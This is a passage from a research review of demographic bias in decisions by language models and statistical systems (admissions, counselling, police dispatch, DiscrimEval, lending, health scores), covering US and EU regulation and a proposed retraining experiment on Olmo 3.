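Most of the mortgage tests found a disadvantage for Black applicants. Tests of other decisions have found both advantages and disadvantages, sometimes for the same group.

### College admissions

For *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 fictitious applicants to US colleges. They used published statistics to make the profiles realistic, so richer applicants tended to have better test scores and more activities. Each profile also included four signs of family background: the applicant's ZIP code, type of high school, eligibility for a low-income fee waiver, and whether they would be the first in their family to go to college. Four open models then acted as admissions officers for 60 real colleges and answered about 5 million prompts.

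The researchers used regression to compare applicants who ranked in the same fifth for academic performance. This wasn't a strict matched-applicant test, because the applicants differed in many ways at once. Even within each fifth, richer applicants probably had slightly better records, which would hide part of any preference for poorer ones.

The models consistently favoured applicants who had a fee waiver or would be the first in their family at college. When the prompt stated the college's acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 4.15 in Gemma 2, 2.42 in Mistral and 1.59 in Qwen 2. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission without the waiver would have a 51%, 38% or 28% chance with it, respectively. Moving up one fifth in academic performance multiplied the odds by between 2.45 and 3.83. The fourth model, Llama 3.1, rejected nearly everyone.

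However, the models slightly preferred applicants from richer ZIP codes and private schools, which are less direct signs of wealth. Their preference for poorer applicants therefore seems to be a response to explicit markers of hardship. Admissions guidance encourages colleges to consider such markers, so some people would call this preference good judgment rather than bias. But colleges seem to give these markers less weight than the models did, and the models sometimes marked down strong applicants because they reported no hardship.

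According to the paper's abstract, models favor poorer applicants more strongly when they have to explain their decisions. The detailed results are less clear. The models often cited hardship as a reason for admission, and they reversed more rejections for poorer applicants than for richer ones. But in the regression on about 240,000 explained decisions, the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status were generally smaller than in decisions made without explanations.

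Nghiem and colleagues varied only family background, and their profiles contained no essays. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment on other characteristics, in which language models discriminated against protected groups in admission to a law-school course. Instructions in the prompt largely removed the effect.

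### School counselling

Models gave less favourable advice about the futures of poorer students. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, to act as experienced school counsellors. Each case described either "a student" or a student with one of 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "Asian female". The models answered questions about the student on four-point scales, one of which ran from recommending work after high school to recommending a good university. The test produced 243,000 responses.

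In some cases the model received only a label and no other facts about the student. On plans after graduation, it then rated low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above. Differences by race depended on the question. Black female students scored 0.37 points above the unlabelled student in college counselling, while Hispanic male students scored 0.36 points below in decisions about extracurricular activities. Ratings based only on a label are guesses, and they may reflect real statistics about where poorer students end up, but a counsellor who acted on them would still disadvantage a student because of their background.

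The gaps were smaller when the description gave concrete facts about the student. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones such as "GPA 2.8, attendance 88%". Part of this drop may be an artefact, because very strong or very weak records push every answer towards the same end of the scale and leave little room for a gap. But the average gap for socioeconomic groups also fell from 0.31 with only a label to 0.08 with a middling record, so the facts probably did reduce the gaps.

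Using an unlabelled student for comparison can mislead. When the case described the student as disengaged and gave no grades, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. A preference for particular groups can't easily explain this, since almost all of them gained. Perhaps any personal detail makes the rating less harsh. Comparing two labelled groups, such as low-income and affluent students, largely avoids the problem.

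The gaps also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 had the smallest, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 groups. Grok had the widest gap between rich and poor students. Only DeepSeek Reasoner still had large gaps when it was given a student's grades and attendance.

### Emergency police calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, also found larger gaps in unclear cases. They wrote 15 pairs of fictitious emergency calls, in English and Mandarin. The two calls in a pair differed in one detail, such as whether the caller mentioned that a man wore Islamic dress. The researchers gave the transcripts to 11 models, asked for a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response), and collected 19,800 answers.

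The average gap was 0.015 levels for violent events in progress and 0.207 for unclear situations, such as a man loitering near a monument. The models were instructed to rate crimes in progress at level 4, so they had little to decide on those calls.

These results could also arise if models give demographic details the same weight regardless of how much other information they have. Suppose that mentioning a group always adds 0.3 to the log odds of "yes". An applicant with a 50% chance then rises to 57%, while one with a 95% chance rises only to 96%, so the gap is easy to see only in the uncertain case. If so, extra information narrows the gap only when it makes the case more clear-cut.

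The direction of the gaps varied from call to call. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag by 0.39 levels in English, but lowered the priority of the call about the man near the monument by 0.23. A few models produced most of that decrease, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the priority by 1.67 levels. When a caller reported being followed home, the models gave a female caller higher priority than a male one. In a similar call, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.22 levels.

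The gaps differed by language too. The average gender gap was 0.079 levels in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the average race gap was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. An agency that tested a model only in English could therefore underestimate its gender gap in Mandarin. The Mandarin calls also used Chinese place names and institutions, so the setting may account for some of the difference.

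The race and religion results are harder to interpret than the gender results. The researchers compared a call that mentioned a Black man with one that gave no racial description, never with one that mentioned a white man, so the models may have reacted to the presence of a description rather than to the race. It is also unclear who benefits from a higher priority, because it brings the caller help sooner but also sends police to the suspect.

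### The DiscrimEval benchmark

Tests of single decisions are hard to compare because they use different models, groups and scales. DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, covers 70 decisions in one format, including loans, organ transplants, parole and scholarships. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those that seemed unsuitable. In every scenario, "yes" was supposed to be the better answer for the person. Pairing each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gives 9,450 prompts. Each group's score is the difference between its log odds of "yes" and the log odds for a 60-year-old white man.

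Claude 2.0, the first model tested, favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects for race were much smaller when names replaced explicit labels. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to ignore the person's demographics, cut the average score to about 0.15. The new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

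The benchmark has since turned out to have serious faults. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found five unusable scenarios. In one, "yes" meant permanently suspending the person's account. The wording also varied with the group. One version of a military recruiting scenario described a Black woman who, "while young, has great potential", but the version for a white woman left out "while young". Some of the measured gap could therefore come from the model that wrote the prompts rather than the model under test.

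Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 of the scenarios so that only race, gender and the necessary grammar changed. They dropped age because the original prompts included people such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. Race and gender still affected the answers of both models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5. Both favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. The benchmark's faults therefore don't explain the whole pattern.

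They also measured how far a model's answers were from those it gave when the text didn't mention race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85 points of log odds. Telling it to ignore race and gender narrowed some of the differences between groups but increased this distance to 4.64. Asking what it would have decided without the information increased it to 9.24. This doesn't contradict the high correlation for Claude 2.0, because a shift that affects every answer equally doesn't change a correlation. But such a shift can change who gets a loan. Deleting the details and asking a fresh copy of the model is safer than telling the model to ignore them.

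In the newest study, *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", which developers build to return a quick choice with a probability. Software can act on that choice directly. Havinga used the original wording, including its faults. Five of the six models favoured women over men by 0.05 to 0.10 in log odds, which would raise a 50% chance to between 51% and 53%. Almost all the effects for non-white groups were also positive.

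Such small shifts seldom change a decision. Replacing a man with a woman changed between 1% and 3.5% of the models' top answers. In almost all of these cases, the model's confidence was low for at least one of the two answers. A company could therefore send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, though one applicant might then get an instant approval while an otherwise identical one had to wait.

### Paraphrases and medical decisions

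A model can change its answer after any edit to a prompt, even one unrelated to a person's group. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

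Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, an earlier test in which models made triage decisions, such as whether a patient needed a visit. That study had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They compared each change in gender or style with a paraphrase that altered about as much of the text. The change had a larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of 120 statistical tests, and all five involved colourful language rather than gender. They also re-analysed a study of racial disparities in pain treatment, where a neutral edit had a matching effect for four of the five significant group effects.

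Researchers used DiscrimEval to make 14 comparisons between groups with two Llama 3.1 models. Changing the group never had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing the prompt. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log odds of "yes" by 1 on average, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

The result is weaker evidence against bias than it appears, because these tests measured how much the answers changed but not in which direction. If a paraphrase moved the log odds up by one point in half of the 70 scenarios and down by one point in the other half, while the word "Black" moved them up by one point in all 70, the tests would find no difference between the two edits. Yet only the word would change the average log odds. When Yang and colleagues did test for direction, in a task where models identified people's occupations from biographies, they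 found a clear gender bias.

Any study that counts changed answers, including the medical studies, therefore needs paraphrases as a control. The effects of paraphrasing give less reason to doubt an average shift that is in the same direction across many scenarios and models.

### Decisions and summaries in Dutch and English

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) adapted the DiscrimEval scenarios with the Dutch employment and benefits agency, UWV. The researchers removed American references, translated the texts into Dutch and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in both languages. When the prompts stated the applicant's background, both models favoured African-American applicants over European-American ones. They also tended to favour women and younger people. The models favoured broadly the same groups in both languages, although the gaps were often larger in Dutch. The two models differed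 in how they treated other minorities. For example, GPT-3.5 disfavoured Turkish applicants, while GPT-4o treated them much like European-American ones.

In Dutch, GPT-4o's average probability of "yes" was 3.7 percentage points higher for African-American than for European-American applicants. But in most scenarios the answer was nearly certain whoever applied. In the ten where it was in doubt, the gap was 19.5 points. Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, but averaging over many nearly certain answers can hide a large gap in the uncertain ones.

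The researchers also had the models summarise each case, masked any words in the summary that revealed the person's group, and asked for a decision based on the masked summary. Almost all the differences between groups disappeared. This is reassuring for a lender that uses a language model only to condense documents for another system. However, the original texts averaged 120 words, so the models had little to leave out. A long medical record or loan file would give a model more chances to emphasise different facts about different people.

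### One cause or several

This table shows the direction of some of the gaps. The sizes are not comparable between rows, because the studies used different scales.

| Decision | Group | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| College admission | Applicants with a fee waiver | Favoured; odds 1.6 to 4.2 times as high | Nghiem and colleagues |
| Plans after graduation, label only | Low-income students | Disfavoured; −0.59 on a four-point scale | Adamczyk and colleagues |
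| College counselling, label only | Black female students | Favoured; +0.37 on a four-point scale | Adamczyk and colleagues |
| Police call about an abandoned bag | Man with signs of being Muslim | Higher priority; +0.39 levels | Guey and colleagues |
| Police call about loitering | Man with signs of being Muslim | Lower priority; −0.23 levels | Guey and colleagues |
| Medical exam questions | Patients with gender swapped | No more changes than after a paraphrase | Yang and colleagues |
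| 70 varied decisions, Claude 2.0 | Women and non-white people | Favoured | Tamkin and colleagues |
| 70 varied decisions, Claude 2.0 | People over 60 | Disfavoured | Tamkin and colleagues |
| 70 varied decisions, GPT-4o in Dutch | African-American applicants | Favoured; +3.7 percentage points | Huijzer and Chen |
| 70 varied decisions, 2026 decision models | Women | Favoured by five of six models; +0.05 to +0.10 in log odds | Havinga |

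None of these tests varied disability, so they can't show whether the penalty for disabled candidates in the hiring study extends to admissions or medicine.

These tests add to the doubt, raised by the mortgage and hiring results, that training gives models one general bias for or against each group. Poorer students gained in admissions but lost in counselling, and Black applicants lost in most of the mortgage tests but gained on DiscrimEval. Differences between models can't explain every reversal, since the same 11 models responded in opposite ways to the man with the bag and the man at the monument.

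The DiscrimEval results seem more likely to have a shared cause, because models from several developers favoured women and Black people, and several also disfavoured older people. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter. They also suggest that the model may have generalised too far from examples meant to counter racism and sexism, and so favoured the groups concerned. Huijzer and Chen also suggest this kind of overcorrection, as do Adamczyk and colleagues.

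None of these researchers examined the alignment data. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all answered versions of the same 70 questions. The best experimental support is still Demir and colleagues' finding that DiscrimEval gaps grew during reinforcement learning, but their experiment didn't test the effect of examples about racism or sexism.

The overcorrection explanation also predicts little until someone counts what the training examples contain, because safety training can be used to explain both large and small gaps. Overcorrection should produce large gaps in favour of the groups that developers worry about most. But Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the gaps they found for race were smaller than those for religion, since developers have worked harder on race.

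The wording of the task explains some of the reversals better. An admissions officer decides who should get an opportunity, while a counsellor rating a student's prospects predicts what will happen. Training text could easily teach a model both that poor students deserve a chance and that they seldom reach the best universities. The first lesson would help them in admissions and the second would hurt them in counselling. The same text could then cause opposite gaps, and nobody could predict the direction without knowing the question. Researchers could test this by asking the same models both questions about the same student profiles.

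Missing information seems to affect mainly the size of a gap, but it can also change the gap's direction. Adamczyk and colleagues asked models whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When the description was vaguely positive, the models attributed the difficulties to lack of effort more for immigrant students than for the unlabelled student, by 0.25 points. When the description listed average grades and attendance, they did so less for immigrant students, by 0.30 points. An audit that uses short, vague descriptions could therefore get the direction wrong for a school that gives the model full records.

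## Records of decision systems in use

Records of past decisions concern real applicants, whereas a matched-applicant test doesn't affect whether anyone gets a loan. Many records also include what happened next, such as whether a borrower repaid. They can show how flaws in a system's data harm people, and how hard it is to identify the cause. But most come from statistical models fitted to past cases, so they can't show that text about one subject changed a language model's decisions about another.

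### Thin files

A credit score uses someone's borrowing history to estimate how likely they are to fall behind on payments. A person whose only account is a credit card opened last year has a thin file, so their score is based on little information. With thin files, the data contain little about each person even if their group contributes plenty of people, whereas the theory of noisy estimates concerned groups that contributed too few.

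In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit reports of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They used AUC to measure the accuracy of a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0. AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random person who kept up payments above a random person who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

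They then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of whom belonged to a minority. Reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally had virtually no effect on the accuracy gap, and neither did training a separate model for each group. The minority's small share of the training data therefore did not cause the gap.

Differences in the contents of credit files explained about half of the gap in score accuracy. The scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before, another group in which minorities were overrepresented. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict.

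In Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending, the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. If a lender has only the score, and the noise for majority applicants varies as much as true risk does, a lender blending the score with the group average should give the score half the weight for a majority applicant but only 1/(1 + 2.2²), or 17%, for a minority applicant. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half, though this depends on their model's assumptions about how risk is distributed. They also describe a feedback loop in which people who can't get credit build up less history and so remain hard to assess.

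### Selective labels

A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) reports on 390,644 applications to the US online lender LendingClub in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if all of them would have, to 89%, if none would have. Assumptions can narrow that range, but there is little evidence to support them for groups in which the lender approved nobody. LendingClub made no loans to applicants with scores below 660 or no usable score, who made up 60% of those it rejected.

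Lenders often estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a published example from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. One form of reject inference needs a fact about applicants that is related to repayment but had no influence of its own on the bank's decision. The paper concludes that the bank's data don't contain the information this method needs.

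The problem is worse for a group that lenders have often refused, because the few members with a repayment record are probably its strongest applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers gave misleading estimates of credit models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Blattner and Nelson partly addressed this by checking whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. More than 90% of their applicants had at least one other loan or card.

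### Approvals and prices

The best-known studies of mortgage records describe lending before language models. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the interest rates of borrowers with equal credit risk. They used mortgages guaranteed by government-backed companies or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), on which lenders bear little of the default risk. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly more, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Matched-applicant tests can't produce such a figure because they don't record what anyone paid. Moving the process online didn't reliably remove the gap in rates. Online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on mortgages sold to the government-backed companies, and smaller on some FHA mortgages.

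Measured gaps in approval rates depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential records from 2018 and 2019, when lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The gap was 2 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for credit scores, debts, loan size relative to property value and the advice of race-blind underwriting software. A comparable study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points. The remaining 2-point gap probably overstates unequal treatment. It was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at strict ones, which suggests that the records lacked some risk factors.

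Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained difference in interest rates of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. GPT-4 Turbo added 35 basis points for Black applicants when the application stated their race. The studies' designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the language model looks considerably worse than the lenders it might replace. However, Bhutta and colleagues adjust for a credit score that is noisier for minorities, so their results don't measure the harm that noise causes.

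More powerful statistical models can also benefit some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. The researchers' summary of an earlier version, published on the economics site VoxEU, covers about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted a lower default risk than a standard logistic regression for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers and about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

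Neither the logistic regression nor the random forest used race. To test whether the random forest was in effect using other variables as a proxy for race, the researchers added race to the logistic regression. This produced less than 10% of the total gain in accuracy, so most of the gain came from more complicated patterns in permitted variables such as income. In their simulated market, machine learning made interest rates more unequal but helped disadvantaged groups get approved. No lender made these decisions. The data also contain only mortgages that lenders had granted, so selective labels could affect the result.

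Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe and found that a more complex model made approvals more unequal. With a logistic regression, a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group was approved at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. With a neural network, the ratio fell to 0.58, although the AUC rose from 0.734 to 0.792. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011.

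This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that reweighting had almost no effect. They gave the groups equal influence and measured how accurately a model ranked the members of each. Alcarva's reweighing, the usual method in fairness research, adjusts the examples so that group and repayment are no longer related in the data, and Alcarva measured approvals. A model can therefore approve groups at equal rates and still predict poorly which members of the disadvantaged group will repay.

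### An audit of an automated lender

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 personal loans from 2019 by a US online lender that approves and prices loans without human involvement. They had unusually good access to the lender's records, with every variable its model used and every monthly repayment. They compared the lender's profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same return, and a higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharges it.

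Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers therefore got favourable prices and women got unfavourable ones. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskier groups, so this aim would have produced gaps in the opposite direction.

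The cause is probably error in the lender's risk estimates. The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables. This model underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and overestimated them among women. Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, but fair-lending law would forbid doing so. The correction would have lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised it by 1.5 points for women. It barely changed the model's overall accuracy (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667), so a lender that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss such errors.

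Even with this much information, Coots and colleagues couldn't say why the errors arose. The permitted variables may leave out something relevant, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in a bad month. Retraining the model could test whether the training data were responsible, but lenders rarely give outsiders the model or the data. US lenders also aren't allowed to collect applicants' race except for mortgages, so Coots and colleagues had to estimate it from names and addresses. Because only approved borrowers have a repayment record, the profit test can't detect applicants whom the lender unfairly refused.

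### A health-care score with the wrong target

In health care, researchers traced a racial gap to a choice made in training. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial risk score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing support. They had the scores, the data behind them and later health outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

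Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Ranking patients so that equally sick people had equal priority would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care over the next year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. More data on Black patients would not have helped, because the model would have learned to predict their lower costs more precisely.

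The researchers confirmed this by training new models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Because only the target changed, the difference can be attributed to it, whereas the lending records don't support that kind of causal conclusion. The developer then worked with the researchers on a score that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

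### US law on testing and disclosure

Someone who suspects that a lender's model is unfair can seldom get the data to prove it, so they depend heavily on what the law requires lenders to test and disclose. US federal rules on disparate impact have recently weakened. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" under which disparate impact could be illegal.

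On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the disparate impact test, effective July 21. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm, the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that the new reading contradicts 50 years of authority from Congress, courts and regulators, so courts may reject it.

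The change matters because uneven data often produce disparate impact. For example, a model may apply the same rule to everyone but have noisy scores for people with little credit history. A lender would still break the law if its language model refused an applicant because the file says "Black". The wheelchair user has weaker protection because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't list disability among its protected characteristics, though the Fair Housing Act does for mortgages. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. Leung (2026), writing for a compliance business, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact in lending.

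Bank supervisors have said little about how to test AI for fairness. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new model-risk guidance that withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models (OCC, 2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*).

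In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it sets no new expectations for banks, so it can't by itself require them to look for gaps between groups or find out what data a model was trained on.

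Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group objects to the framework because it ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse decision. The law already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but independent audits would be new.

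State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use if they choose.

The strongest US disclosure rules concern outcomes. Mortgage lenders must report their decisions along with applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, which made the study by Bhutta and colleagues possible. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly independent audit, broken down by sex, race and ethnicity. The audit doesn't have to cover disability or age, the two characteristics for which disadvantages grew after alignment training in the hiring experiments.

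### European rules and court-ordered disclosure

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to train, validate and test them on data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative", and to examine that data for biases that could lead to discrimination. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, decide on admission to education or screen job applicants. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2, 2027.

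Article 10 of the EU AI Act suits a credit model trained on repayment records better than a general-purpose language model that a bank only prompts. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes the main sources, but it need not state how often disabled people appear in the data or how they are described. A bank could therefore read it without learning about imbalances that might affect its applicants.

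Courts have sometimes forced more disclosure. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was denied a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company says the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or data-protection authority, which decides what the person may see. The ruling helps people understand their own refusals, but it doesn't give researchers the thousands of applicant records they would need to measure a gap between groups.

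Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and cut many of the budgets without explaining how it had calculated the new amounts. The state called the formula a trade secret, but in *K.W. v. Armstrong* a federal court made it disclose the formula, and in 2016 ruled that the system violated the recipients' right to due process. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the recipients, the case revealed that the developers had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and implausible entries, and built the formula on the rest.

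## The experiment that would connect data to decisions

To find out whether text about one subject changes a language model's decisions about another, researchers would have to change the text, retrain the model and compare its decisions. Nadkarni and colleagues did this for pronouns and job titles. No one seems to have published an experiment that changes how a group is represented in alignment data and then tests the retrained model's decisions on loans, admissions or hiring.

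The design below is a new proposal for that experiment, with two companion studies. Nobody has run any of them. Several of the numbers are assumptions that a pilot should replace.

### Five versions of one model

The natural starting point is the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3, because its alignment data are public and Wang and colleagues have already counted part of them. Researchers would train it on five versions of the example conversations:

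| Version | Change to the example conversations |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Disability content | Add conversations about how people treat or should treat disabled people, until disability has as much of this material as race |
| Bare mentions | Add the same number of conversations that mention a disabled person but don't discuss anyone's treatment |
| Unrelated text | Add the same number of conversations about, say, gardening |
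| Less race content | Replace some conversations about the treatment of racial groups with ones that only mention race |

The experiment would add less than 0.1% to Olmo 3's full set of about 2.15 million example conversations. About 5,600 of the safety conversations mention race, so at most 5,600 discuss how people treat racial groups. There is 33% less of this material about disability, so closing the gap would take at most about 1,900 new conversations. Enough of these would have to argue for equal standing to also close the 40% gap in such arguments.

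If such a small change had no effect, that would count against Wang and colleagues' explanation, because the imbalance they point to is no larger. Transfer might still be possible, and a sixth version with ten times as much disability content could test that.

The added or replaced text must not be about loans, admissions or hiring, because then the experiment would no longer test transfer. This is difficult because much writing about disability rights is about jobs. The new conversations could be about public transport, sport, friendships or visits to the doctor. They should also match the existing safety conversations in length and in how often the model refuses a request. Otherwise the versions of the model might differ in how readily they refuse, which could itself affect a decision.

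If another model writes the conversations, its biases could get into them, as Trhlik and colleagues suspected when a larger model rewrote toxic sentences. Disabled people should write some of the disability conversations and check a sample of the rest. Each training run should use a fresh sample of conversations, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one batch.

Researchers could sensibly begin with the example conversations alone, because in Olmo 3 nearly all the growth in the age penalty that Bone and colleagues measured happened at that stage. If the versions differ there, researchers could put two of them through preference training and reinforcement learning to see whether the difference lasts.

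### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected change from the original version under three explanations. It describes shifts because the starting gap may favour a group in one kind of decision and disfavour it in another.

| Version | If mentions matter | If content matters | If nothing transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability content | Shift towards disabled applicants | Shift towards disabled applicants | No change |
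| Bare mentions | Shift towards disabled applicants | No change | No change |
| Unrelated text | No change | No change | No change |
| Less race content | No change | Shift against Black applicants | No change |

The most important comparison is between the model trained on disability content and the one trained on unrelated text. Both receive the same amount of extra training, so a difference between them must come from the subject of the added text or from chance. The version trained on text that only mentions the group can then be used to test whether naming the group is enough to produce that difference.

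The version with less race content repeats the test on another group. It could also show whether the amount of text about a group matters or only its share of the data. If disabled applicants fared better when race content was reduced and the text about disability stayed the same, the share would matter.

Disability content could also make the disability penalty worse. Text about accommodation might teach a model to link disability with cost, so the analysis should look for shifts in both directions. If the penalty stayed the same in every version, it would more likely come from the base model, with alignment training only amplifying it. Researchers would then have to edit the general training text, which is a much bigger job.

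### How many choices and training runs

Suppose that every test pair has one disabled and one non-disabled applicant, and that the model picks each about half the time. A single choice then has a variance of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4 on the log-odds scale. With N choices per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is √(8/N). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors. For a change of 0.05 in log odds, this gives

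$$N = \frac{2.8^2 \times 8}{0.05^2} \approx 25{,}000$$

choices per version. A change of 0.05 would raise a 50% chance to 51.2%. It is a sensible target because alignment training changed the disability gap by 0.053 in the hiring study by Wang and colleagues. But disability content might reverse only half of that change, and detecting half the effect takes four times as many choices.

Tests of this size are practical. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 paired job postings. It found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations of models, which is a reason to repeat any Olmo 3 result on another model family.

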